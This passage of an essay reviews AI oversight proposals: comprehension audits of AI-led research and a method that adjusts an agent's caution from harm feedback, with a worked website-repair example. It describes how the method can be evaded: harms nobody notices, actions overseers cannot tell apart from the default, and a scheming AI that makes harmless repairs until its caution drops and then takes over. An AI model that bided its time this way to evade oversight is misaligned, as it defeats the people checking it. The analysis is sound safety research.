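Dai's point about preparation applies here too. Bodkin and colleagues expect the audits themselves to take little time, but the auditors might choose any piece of work, so researchers would have to understand every piece. The purpose of the audits is to make researchers do this preparation. The preparation would also be the main drawback, because research could go no faster than people could follow it.

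The evidence that people are losing track is fairly good. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development, completing most of each task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result without understanding it. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code, with far fewer on code from automated accounts. They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming tool understood it less well.

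Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less understanding, because some code may be easier to review or the reviewers may discuss it elsewhere. There is much less evidence for the remedy than for the problem. One older experiment found that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision, but it didn't test whether audits make AI research safer. A team could fully explain its training method and still not know that the resulting model was waiting for a chance to defect.

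### Agents that become more cautious after mistakes

Comprehension audits would slow the increase in capability from one model to the next. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) designed a way to adjust a single agent's caution while it works. The agent scores each possible action for usefulness (U). Several weaker overseers, which can be small models or simple rules, also score each action. One possible action is always a safe default, such as doing nothing or asking a person.

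The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for the default. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of:

U − λΔ

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose an agent looks after a shop's website and finds a problem with customers' passwords. It could rewrite the whole login system, make a small repair, or leave the system alone and ask the owner.

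| Action | Usefulness U | Penalty Δ | Value if λ = 1 | Value if λ = 2 | Value if λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the system | 10 | 4 | **6** | 2 | −18 |
| Make a small repair | 6 | 1 | 5 | **4** | −1 |
| Ask the owner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The overseers only have to score a risky action differently from the default. They don't have to agree about what the agent should do or understand the whole plan. The method penalises any difference, so it also penalises the agent for an action that the overseers think is much better than asking the owner.

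After every action, the method adjusts λ according to whether the action did any harm:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here harm is 1 if something went wrong and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm users will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5 per cent and η at 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of a harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below one in 20.

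Overman and Bayati proved that this holds even if an opponent chooses the situations the agent meets, as long as enough caution would eventually make the agent safe. They also tested the method on programming tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm, and on text-based games that record unethical choices. In both, the rate of harm came close to the chosen target. In the games, the agents behaved much more ethically and still earned their rewards.

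The method corrects itself when the overseers turn out to be unreliable, which is an advantage over a rule that someone sets once and leaves alone. But it needs someone to notice each harmful action. If the login system leaks passwords for a year before anyone finds out, λ will fall throughout that year. The method also can't prevent an action that every overseer scores exactly like the default, because that action has no penalty at any value of λ.

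The method also makes the agent more cautious only after harm has happened. Suppose λ starts at 2 and rewriting the login system would be disastrous. The agent makes small repairs at first, and each harmless one lowers λ by 0.05. After 14 of them, λ is 1.3 and the rewrite scores higher than another repair, so the agent goes ahead. The disaster raises λ to 2.25, and the agent becomes careful again. One such mistake in 20 decisions may be tolerable when the result is a broken website, but a single one would be enough for an AI that had made the 14 harmless repairs while waiting for a chance to take over.
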